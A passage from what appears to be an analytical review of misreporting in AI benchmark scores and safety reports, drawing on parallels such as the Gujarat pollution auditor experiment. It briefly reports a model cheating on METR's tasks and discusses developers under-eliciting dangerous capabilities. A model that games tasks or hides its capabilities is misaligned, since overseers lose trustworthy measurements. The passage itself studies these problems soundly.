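Full disclosure raised the number of correct answers in that market by about 30 per cent, compared with no disclosure. But participants who received it still handed over only 58 per cent of their decisions, and earned nearly a fifth less than they would have by always using a good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this. They tested full disclosure only where nine of the ten systems were bad, so their results don't show how much it would help in a market with more good systems.

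Participants who saw no labels overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. They hardly improved, although they learned after every decision whether the answer was right. The informed reader in the model of reports corrects for average inflation. The participants couldn't learn a simpler average in much easier conditions, so the naive reader may be more realistic.

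The experiment had no human sellers, so it doesn't show whether sellers are honest. The researchers chose what to disclose about each system, and all the labels were true. A bad system with a high label is more like a model trained for a benchmark, whose score is real but doesn't carry over to the buyer's work. The seller of such a model misleads buyers by withholding what they need to interpret the score.

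### Racing against another player

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. The players also earned points in each round:

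| A player's choice | Points if the opponent is safe | Points if the opponent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the players split them if they were level. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had been unsafe in six of nine rounds, with a maximum of 60 per cent, faced a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

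Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. Players did not act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 players.

The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. When two players were level, a player who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if the opponent had just been unsafe. Players who chose unsafe development in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

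The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen safely, being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and a similar analysis that left out players' first choices found a smaller, non-significant effect (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafely against a safe opponent, the same estimates suggest that players took slightly more risks when ahead than when behind.

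Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these findings came from exploratory analysis done after the planned tests failed. Researchers who search data for patterns will find some by chance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the results. The two also warn that the patterns are associations, so one player's move may not have caused the other's. The game also leaves out a central feature of the AI race. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues a disaster harms everyone.

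If the results hold up, they suggest that people respond more to what a competitor does than to how far ahead it is. A developer that falsely claimed to be careful might then influence its rivals more than one that lied about its progress. But the players could see each other's real moves and progress, so they could not lie about either.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same kind of race. Over the first five rounds, individual models chose unsafe development 17 to 83 per cent of the time, while people did so 56 per cent of the time. It is doubtful whether such models understand the game, because in a separate check a small model recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to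 the models and instructions they tested. The results are therefore a poor guide to what companies would do.

No published experiment appears to let players in an AI race misreport their progress or their safety. Researchers could adapt the game by hiding each player's moves from the opponent and having both players report their own positions after every round. Some pairs would see the true positions, some would see only the reports, and some would see reports that had a one-in-five chance of being checked, with a fine for false ones. Researchers could then measure whether false reports make players act less safely, and whether leading players exaggerate or hide their lead.

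### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how to make reports more honest comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly emissions audits. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

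Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly selected about half of them for two years of new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
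- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of these plants without warning the auditors, which showed how accurate ordinary audits were.

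Auditors' readings under the old system were very inaccurate. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors put 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit, but only 19 per cent of the repeat readings fell in that range. The auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit, while the repeat readings put 59 per cent over it. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

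The threshold model predicts this kind of cluster, but a cluster alone wouldn't have proved that anyone lied. Plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit to suit them. The repeat readings ruled out both explanations, because the true emissions showed no such cluster. A cluster of AI test scores just below a capability threshold would need a similar check before anyone could call it misreporting.

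The auditors also reported too few very clean plants, probably because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a very low one. The Gujarat reports therefore look more like the mixture in *LLM eBay*, which pulls reports towards a target from both sides, than like a fixed shift.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant falsely as within the limit, and the average understatement of pollution fell by nearly 70 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations under the new one, so better incentives, rather than better auditors, seem to explain most of the change. Some false reporting remained, since auditors still put 39 per cent of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of repeat readings.

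The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because the plants received all of them together. Duflo and colleagues did find that reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began. That suggests the payments had their own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else may have changed at the same time.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also had pollution readings 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than plants under the old system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because most of the improvement came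 from the dirtiest plants, many of which were still over the limit.

For AI, the experiment is good evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor. It is weaker evidence that the same rules would work equally well, which the later section on audits discusses. An engineer who remeasures a chimney's emissions with the same instruments can expect a similar reading, but someone who repeats a test of dangerous capability may get a different result simply by eliciting the model's abilities better or worse. This makes it harder to tell a dishonest auditor from an unskilled one.

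Plant owners also had good reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten plants. It reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants cut their pollution most. If nobody had acted on the audits, the new rules might have made reports more accurate without reducing pollution.

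## Published capability scores compared with independent tests

The engineers in Gujarat exposed false readings by measuring the same chimneys again. Outsiders with access to the model and the test can check an AI developer's score in much the same way. The gap between the two results is an estimate of how far the published score is from the truth. It includes honest error as well as any deliberate misreporting, and the second test adds some noise.

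### Eight models on GPQA

Epoch AI, a research institute, compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with results from its own standardised runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models were all released between 2023 and 2025. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company endorsed.

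| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

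For GPT-5, the gap is 85.7 − 84.5 = 1.2 points, or 0.55 times Epoch's standard error of 2.2 points. Noise alone would produce a gap at least that large about 59 per cent of the time.

By the usual standard, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 1.96 × 2.2 = 4.3 points for GPT-5. If OpenAI had added 3 points to the score, this test would probably have missed it. The test would have detected an added 4.3 points only about half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink a gap as to widen it.

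None of the eight gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Each comparison is too weak to support that conclusion by itself, but the average is more informative. Excluding Mistral, whose score came from someone else, six of the seven developers reported higher scores than Epoch measured, and the average gap across all seven was 1.1 points. With a standard error of about 1.0, the true average could easily be zero but is unlikely to be much above 3. These developers were therefore probably not all adding 4 points, like the developer in the earlier worked example, though one of them might have been.

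Epoch's check covers a single benchmark and one model per developer, and it assumes that Epoch's own scores are right on average. Epoch also found no evidence that developers had inflated their scores by running a model many times and submitting its most common answer to each question. GPQA is relatively easy to repeat because its questions have fixed answers and the model needs no special tools. Agreement on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that scores would also agree on programming tests or long tasks, where testers have many more choices.

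### Scores that nobody has checked

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. They could match results from different organisations on the same measure in 181 groups, and in 94 of these the results differed by more than their 5 per cent threshold.

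That threshold doesn't account for noise. Two honest testers, each with a standard error of 2.2 points, would differ by more than 5 points about 11 per cent of the time. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the differences in half the groups, unless many of the tests were very small. But Reuel and colleagues counted differences in both directions, so their figure doesn't measure how often scores were inflated.

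It is also hard to find out why two scores differ. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers, and the outsiders gave about 17 per cent of them.

*The novelty exposed* (November 2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found similar problems. Only eight included any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two copied some or all of their competitors' scores from other reports, so a new model's apparent lead might come partly from differences in test procedure.

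Developers that rerun their competitors' models mostly get similar results. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compares 18 published scores for rival models with its own reruns and finds a median difference of about 2 points. Two programming scores differed by roughly 13 points. One of these was Dream-7B's score on HumanEval, which was 57.9 as published and 44.5 in the rerun. *dQwen3.5* attributes the differences to the settings the original developers used to generate answers or clean them up, whereas the rerun applied one method to every model. Using one method is a fair way to compare models, but a developer that reruns its rivals' tests benefits if they score badly.

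### Meta's two versions of Llama 4

Llama 4 Maverick has the largest positive gap in the GPQA table, though at 2.8 points it is well within the noise. Its rating on LMArena caused far more trouble. On this website, also called Chatbot Arena, users ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another would win about 64 per cent of the votes between them.

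Meta's launch text advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but Meta released a different version to the public. On 8 April 2025, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the rated version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. AiNews reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head matchups. The Decoder (2025) noted that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

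Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and had optimised this one for conversation. Neowin reports that a Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated the scores. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena's rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. It objects, however, that Meta didn't say that the rating wasn't for the freely available model.

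The rating was accurate for the model that Meta submitted, so whether this was misreporting depends on what Meta wanted readers to conclude from it. The best evidence of that comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. In a January 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

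LeCun's account is stronger evidence of intent than any gap between scores, because he describes a choice and the reason for it. But he was leaving to found his own company and, according to The Decoder, was very critical of Meta's AI operation, so readers may want to discount his account somewhat. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. If so, people below Zuckerberg probably made the choice without his knowledge. *The Benchmark Trap* treats the case as admitted manipulation, but accepts that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

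### The best of 27 variants

Meta had tested many other versions on LMArena before the launch. Developers could test variants privately and make only one public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) sampled contests on the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. The paper discloses that most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer.

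Choosing the best result inflates a score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model with a true rating of 1200, and noise in the voting gives each copy's rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-rated copy can be expected to score about 2 standard deviations above the true rating, so the developer could publish a rating of about 1220 without changing the model or falsifying a vote.

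| Identical copies | Expected inflation if noise is 10 points | Expected inflation if noise is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

The first few extra copies matter most. Going from 1 copy to 10 adds about 15 points when noise is 10, while going from 27 to 50 adds only 2.5.

Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a Cohere model on the real leaderboard. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 10.

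LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that could publish only the 1069 score would benefit from that noise even though the two copies were equally good.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, so neither number is reliable. LMArena replied that the simulation's results depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely to spread the variants' scores. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That matches the last row of the table if noise is 5 points, which is plausible because more votes mean less noise. A developer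 that tests many variants with few votes each would gain more.

Some of the gain may also be real. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that makes the same case as LMArena, separates luck in the voting from true differences between variants. If the variants' true ratings also had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 would score about 28 points above the average variant, with about 14 points due to luck and 14 to a better model. Helping a developer find its best model is a reasonable use of a leaderboard if the developer then releases that model.

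LMArena also argues that the effect of luck on a rating soon disappears, because users keep voting after a model's release. But if a rating is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes, another 2,000 unbiased votes would still leave the combined rating about 10 points too high. Discarding the pre-release votes would remove the bias at once. LMArena instead planned to mark ratings as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes, and only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel.

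Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address selective publication. The site had said it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases, so readers never see how the other variants did. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. They also accuse LMArena of offering private testing only to favoured companies. LMArena denies this and points out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

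Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how the 27 variants scored, so how much Llama 4's rating was inflated is unknown. The released version's low ranking suggests that customisation raised the rating more than luck did.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems. Most rival models scored around 2 per cent at the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10 per cent.

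Sampling noise can't explain a gap of 15 points. OpenAI's figure may have come from an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. With samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is less than 4 points. The change of problems can't explain the whole gap either. A model that solved 25 per cent of the older set would have solved 45 problems. If the newer set contained all the older problems and the model failed all 110 additions, it would still have scored 45/290, or 15.5 per cent.

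Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software or given the model more computing time per problem. OpenAI's chief research officer had said at the announcement that the result came from "aggressive" computing settings. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, reports that OpenAI had published a lower figure alongside the headline one, and that the lower figure matched Epoch's result. OpenAI replied that it had tuned the released o3 for speed.

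Independent tests support the claim that the model had changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI's 25 per cent therefore seems to have been a real result for a system that customers never received. Careful readers of the announcement could tell that the settings were unusual, but not that the released model would score less than half as much.

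*Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar discrepancy for a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32 per cent of FrontierMath with a programming tool, while Epoch measured 11 per cent with its own set-up. In OpenAI's results, o3-mini also did almost as well on the hardest problems as on the whole set, whereas Epoch found that a version with less computing time did much better on the easiest ones. Epoch said it did not know all the details of OpenAI's methods.

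OpenAI's role in the benchmark made these gaps look worse. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had access to all the solutions except a planned set of 50. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about it. *The Benchmark Trap* adds that OpenAI had given only a verbal promise not to train on the problems.

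But training on the solutions would not explain the gap between 25 and 10 per cent very well. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in Epoch's test too, since most of the problems were the same or came from the same collection. The 50 problems with secret solutions offer a more direct check, because a model trained on the other solutions should do noticeably worse on these. The check is crude with so few problems. For a model that solves about 10 per cent of the problems overall, the scores on the two groups would have to differ by about 9 points to be statistically significant.

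### Several true scores for one model

Even the organisation that runs a benchmark can produce very different scores for the same model. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

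The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, because it tests every model in the same way. The other harness gives a score closer to the best Astra can do, which matters more to someone worried about dangerous capabilities or to a customer who will use the same features. In the equation r = x + d·m + e, the true state x has no definite value until someone specifies the harness. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but quoting it is misleading only if readers think rivals were tested under the same conditions.

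Fortune (2026) found that the launch figures had also changed. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but the published page gave 99.99 per cent. OpenAI said it always verifies results before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. Some scores also changed after publication. In one comparison, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent within three hours and later rose to 83. Fortune also recorded a temporary drop of 2.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Both drops made Astra look better for a while, but their reversal fits hasty corrections better than a plan to mislead.

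Scoring rules can matter even more than the harness. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Success rates usually fall gradually as tasks get longer, so reclassifying a few attempts can change the time horizon a lot. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures are very rough.

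A customer who wants finished work would count cheating as failure. Someone studying what the model might do unsupervised could reasonably want the other figures too. METR published the range, but a developer that published only the most convenient figure would have greatly changed the model's apparent capability without inventing any data.

### Estimating misreporting from its consequences

Outsiders can repeat a test only if they have access to both the test and the model. Without that access, they could look for the consequences a claim would have if it were true, as Zapzalka and colleagues do with American health insurers' diagnoses.

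The method also distinguishes false reports from real change. Insurers claim that they record more illness because they screen patients better, or that their care has changed patients' health. If the additional diagnoses are real, they should predict later outcomes as well as honest diagnoses do. Zapzalka and colleagues estimate the share of reported diagnoses that are false as

(τ′ − τ) / δ′

Here τ is the effect a reported diagnosis seems to have on later outcomes in the insurer's own data. The other two terms come from honest records. τ′ is the effect a real illness would have on the kind of patients who have the diagnosis on file, and δ′ is the effect it would have on the kind who don't.

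Nobody appears to have applied this to AI developers, but we can sketch how it would work. Suppose a developer lists hundreds of jobs that its model can do. In honest tests of similar models, users succeed 50 percentage points more often on jobs the model can really do than on jobs it can't, so τ′ and δ′ are both 50. With this developer's model, users succeed only 40 points more often on the listed jobs than on the others. The estimated share of false claims is (50 − 40)/50, or 20 per cent. If the developer improves its model and truthfully lists more jobs, users will succeed at those too, so the estimate won't rise.

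Insurers have no reason to invent diagnoses that don't affect their payments, so Zapzalka and colleagues used such diagnoses to check their method. Estimated misreporting was close to zero for these, as expected, and well above zero for two diagnoses that raise payments. For one of those two, two of the five insurers had misreporting rates significantly above zero. A similar check on AI developers could use results that they publish but never advertise.

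Other requirements are harder to meet. The method assumes that a real ability helps users equally in the honest data and in the developer's data. If users give newer models harder jobs, they will succeed less often, and an honest developer will seem to be lying. The data must also include everything that affects both the claims and the outcomes, such as users' skill, and no statistical test can confirm that it does. Finally, the method assumes that no developer hides a real ability, so it doesn't suit cases where a developer may understate a dangerous capability.

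The estimates may also be too noisy to be useful. If the effects of 50 and 40 points each had a standard error of 5 points, the estimate of 20 per cent would have a margin of error of about 28 points, even if δ′ were known exactly. The true share of false claims could be anywhere from zero to nearly half. Medicare has records for huge numbers of patients, whereas an AI developer's customers would have to pool their own records of which jobs succeeded.

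If they did, the method might be useful for internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't rerun. For a public benchmark, repeating the test is simpler.

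## What outside reviewers found in developers' safety reports

Outsiders can check a benchmark score by rerunning the test. A safety report is harder to check because the developer also uses its test results to argue that the model is safe enough to release. That conclusion can be unsupported even if every number is right. Most reviewers have therefore run few tests of their own and have instead read the reports to see whether the conclusions follow from the results.

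### Strong results and reassuring conclusions

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the dangerous-capability results of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The clearest example in his post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, is OpenAI's biology testing of o3. OpenAI reported four tests and described the first as close to saturation, meaning that models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. On the other three, its models matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that o3 was still below its high-risk threshold but didn't say what result would have put the model above it.

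Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in the other reports:

| Developer and risk | Reported result | What the developer didn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hacking | 70% on professional-level challenges | What score would be dangerous |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | How human experts would do |
| Google DeepMind, hacking | Low scores | What score would be dangerous |
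| Anthropic, biology (Sonnet 4) | Below its "thresholds of concern" | What most thresholds meant, and which tests decided the matter |
| Anthropic, hacking (Opus 4) | 2 of 4 network challenges solved, up from none | How well it did on three larger simulated networks, beyond "generally higher" than an earlier model that had passed two |

These cases differ in seriousness. DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest that its conclusion was right, but OpenAI's biology scores seem to contradict its conclusion.

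A reader who commented on the post partly defended the companies, arguing that tests are short, while real projects require a model to keep track of a lot of material and learn as it goes. A model might therefore beat experts on a test and still be little help to someone building a weapon, which would justify very high thresholds. This may well be true, but a developer that relies on this argument should include it in the report, where biologists can dispute it. The reader also couldn't see why, on this view, Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous and Sonnet 4 was not.

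Strong scores next to a reassuring conclusion suggest poor reporting more than concealment, since a developer trying to hide a dangerous capability is unlikely to publish evidence of it. An omission in Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models is harder to excuse. Anthropic had said of an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, that it no longer considered one biology test valid for ruling out danger. It didn't mention this in the Claude 4 report, and said only that the models were below the threshold. Anthropic may have had a good reason to trust the test again, but it didn't give one.

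Some developers publish too little about their safety reviews for outsiders to challenge them. *EvalCards* (2025) examined what Google had disclosed about Gemini Flash 2.0. Google's launch post mentioned a review by its Responsibility and Safety Committee, but gave no findings and didn't name the benchmarks the committee used.

In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which judged whether the model pursues aims its makers do not want. Redwood accepted the assessment's conclusion but considered the evidence for it weak.

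For example, suppose a reviewer already thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a model is well aligned. The developer then reports that the model passed a test that 95 per cent of aligned models and 80 per cent of misaligned ones would pass. The reviewer's estimate rises only to 0.855/0.935, or about 91 per cent. The reviewer agrees with the developer, but almost entirely for reasons other than the test. If the developer presents the test as the main reason for confidence, it overstates the evidence without overstating the model's safety. In the equation r = x + d·m + e, the report could still equal the truth.

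Researchers often disagree about how much a test proves, so this kind of disagreement is not a sign of bad faith. But a developer that relies on a test nearly every model passes will get the same reassuring result even if its next model is misaligned.

### One attempt or several

Stein-Perlman's other main complaint is that developers don't try hard enough to bring out what their models can do. His best example comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On a subset of these, Anthropic measured scores of 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, so the gap between the two testers' scores for the same model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's but didn't explain why.

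The gap was larger for Meta. When other researchers repeated some of its hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. According to Stein-Perlman, the model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta was wrong to argue that its tests had ruled out danger.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the quality of the elicitation. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The 65 per cent figure is more relevant for users who can easily recognise a correct answer, because they can run the model ten times and keep the best result. For other users, the 10 per cent figure is more relevant.

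Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on RE-Bench, its only test of AI research ability, based on one attempt. It later recalculated the score using several attempts and got about 0.72. On pass-or-fail tasks, a model with a 15 per cent chance of success on each attempt would have a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. RE-Bench tasks have graded scores, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly, but it shows that a jump of this size doesn't require a change in the model.

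Google published the correction itself, which is evidence that it didn't intend to hide the capability. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's report on the model, the AI's best solutions on RE-Bench scored between 50 and 125 per cent of the best expert solutions. Google judged that the model had not reached the threshold for this kind of capability. A model that can sometimes beat the best expert may still fall well short of automating research. But the higher score raised the question of where the threshold is, which readers need to know and Google didn't settle.

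At the time of Stein-Perlman's review, Anthropic and OpenAI were both reporting single attempts on AI research tasks. Anthropic's choice is harder to explain because it knew the case for the stricter measure. It had previously planned to allow ten attempts, on the grounds that a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably be improved to succeed much more often. Anthropic may have dropped the plan to save money, since ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one, or because it wanted lower scores, and the published record doesn't show which it was.

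All these errors made models look less capable than they were, and so safer. That is only weak evidence of intent, because testers can fail to bring out an ability a model has but can't bring out one it lacks. Stein-Perlman also calls his examples cherry-picked, because the public information doesn't allow a systematic count, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

### Tests with and without safeguards

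A developer can test a model before or after adding safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. Testing before shows what an attacker could do with the model if the safeguards failed, and testing after shows how well the safeguards work. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and two colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue that readers need both.

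Outside reviewers found that companies rarely published results of dangerous-capability tests both with and without a model's safeguards. OpenAI did so for its model o1. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards in place, although it let customers retrain the model on data of their choice, which can remove the safeguards. Meta wrote one sentence on weapons risks for Llama 3.1 and did not make clear whether it meant the model with or without safeguards. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety tests.

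Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not define the term. Refusals count as wrong answers, so any that remain lower the score. A model that could answer 70 per cent of the questions correctly but refuses a fifth of all questions at random would score 56 per cent (0.8 × 70). A developer that reports 56 per cent as the model's unrestricted ability understates that ability, perhaps without noticing.

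Bowen and colleagues compared four models to show what the two kinds of test add to each other. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that models rarely refuse. They had GPT-4o turn these into open-ended requests that an attacker might make, and kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
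|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Reporting only knowledge would have made o1 and GPT-4o look equally risky, and reporting only refusals would have put o1 level with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 would be more useful to someone who got past its safeguards. If the limits are 60 per cent for knowledge and 20 per cent for compliance, GPT-4o fails on both, o1 fails only on knowledge, and the other two models pass. If the knowledge limit is raised to 80 per cent, all four pass on that measure. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the researchers' own summary, calls the limits arbitrary and the comparison a demonstration, not a formal safety assessment.

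The compliance figures are also imprecise because they are based on only 39 requests. The gap between 50 and 15 per cent is about 3.6 standard errors, so GPT-4o very probably complied more often. But a measured rate of 15 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the model's true rate could easily be above the 20 per cent limit.

Bowen and colleagues give two reasons for testing both whether a model could help someone build a weapon and whether it refuses to. Refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more dangerous one, and capability tests show how much harm could follow if someone stole the model or found a way round its safeguards. They are replying to the reasonable objection that a developer needs to prove only that the model can't help or that it reliably refuses, since either would be enough to prevent harm. The case for capability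 tests seems stronger to anyone deciding about a release, because no developer can test every way of getting round a safeguard.

Disclosure has improved in places since that survey. At the time, OpenAI had promised a safety report for o3 but not yet published it; the biology results that Stein-Perlman criticised come from the later reports. Google's *Gemini 2.5* gives results for four areas of risk, including hacking and weapons. But publishing more results doesn't make the conclusions clear, as the o3 report shows. The wide differences between companies suggest that there was no settled reporting practice in 2025. If a report omits a test, the result may have been bad, or the developer may never have run it.

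### Capability gains reported as safety gains

Even a complete report can mislead if its safety benchmarks measure something other than safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether models get higher safety scores simply because they are more capable. The title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, refers to presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of maths and general knowledge. They used a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results. They then measured how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, with Spearman's correlation:

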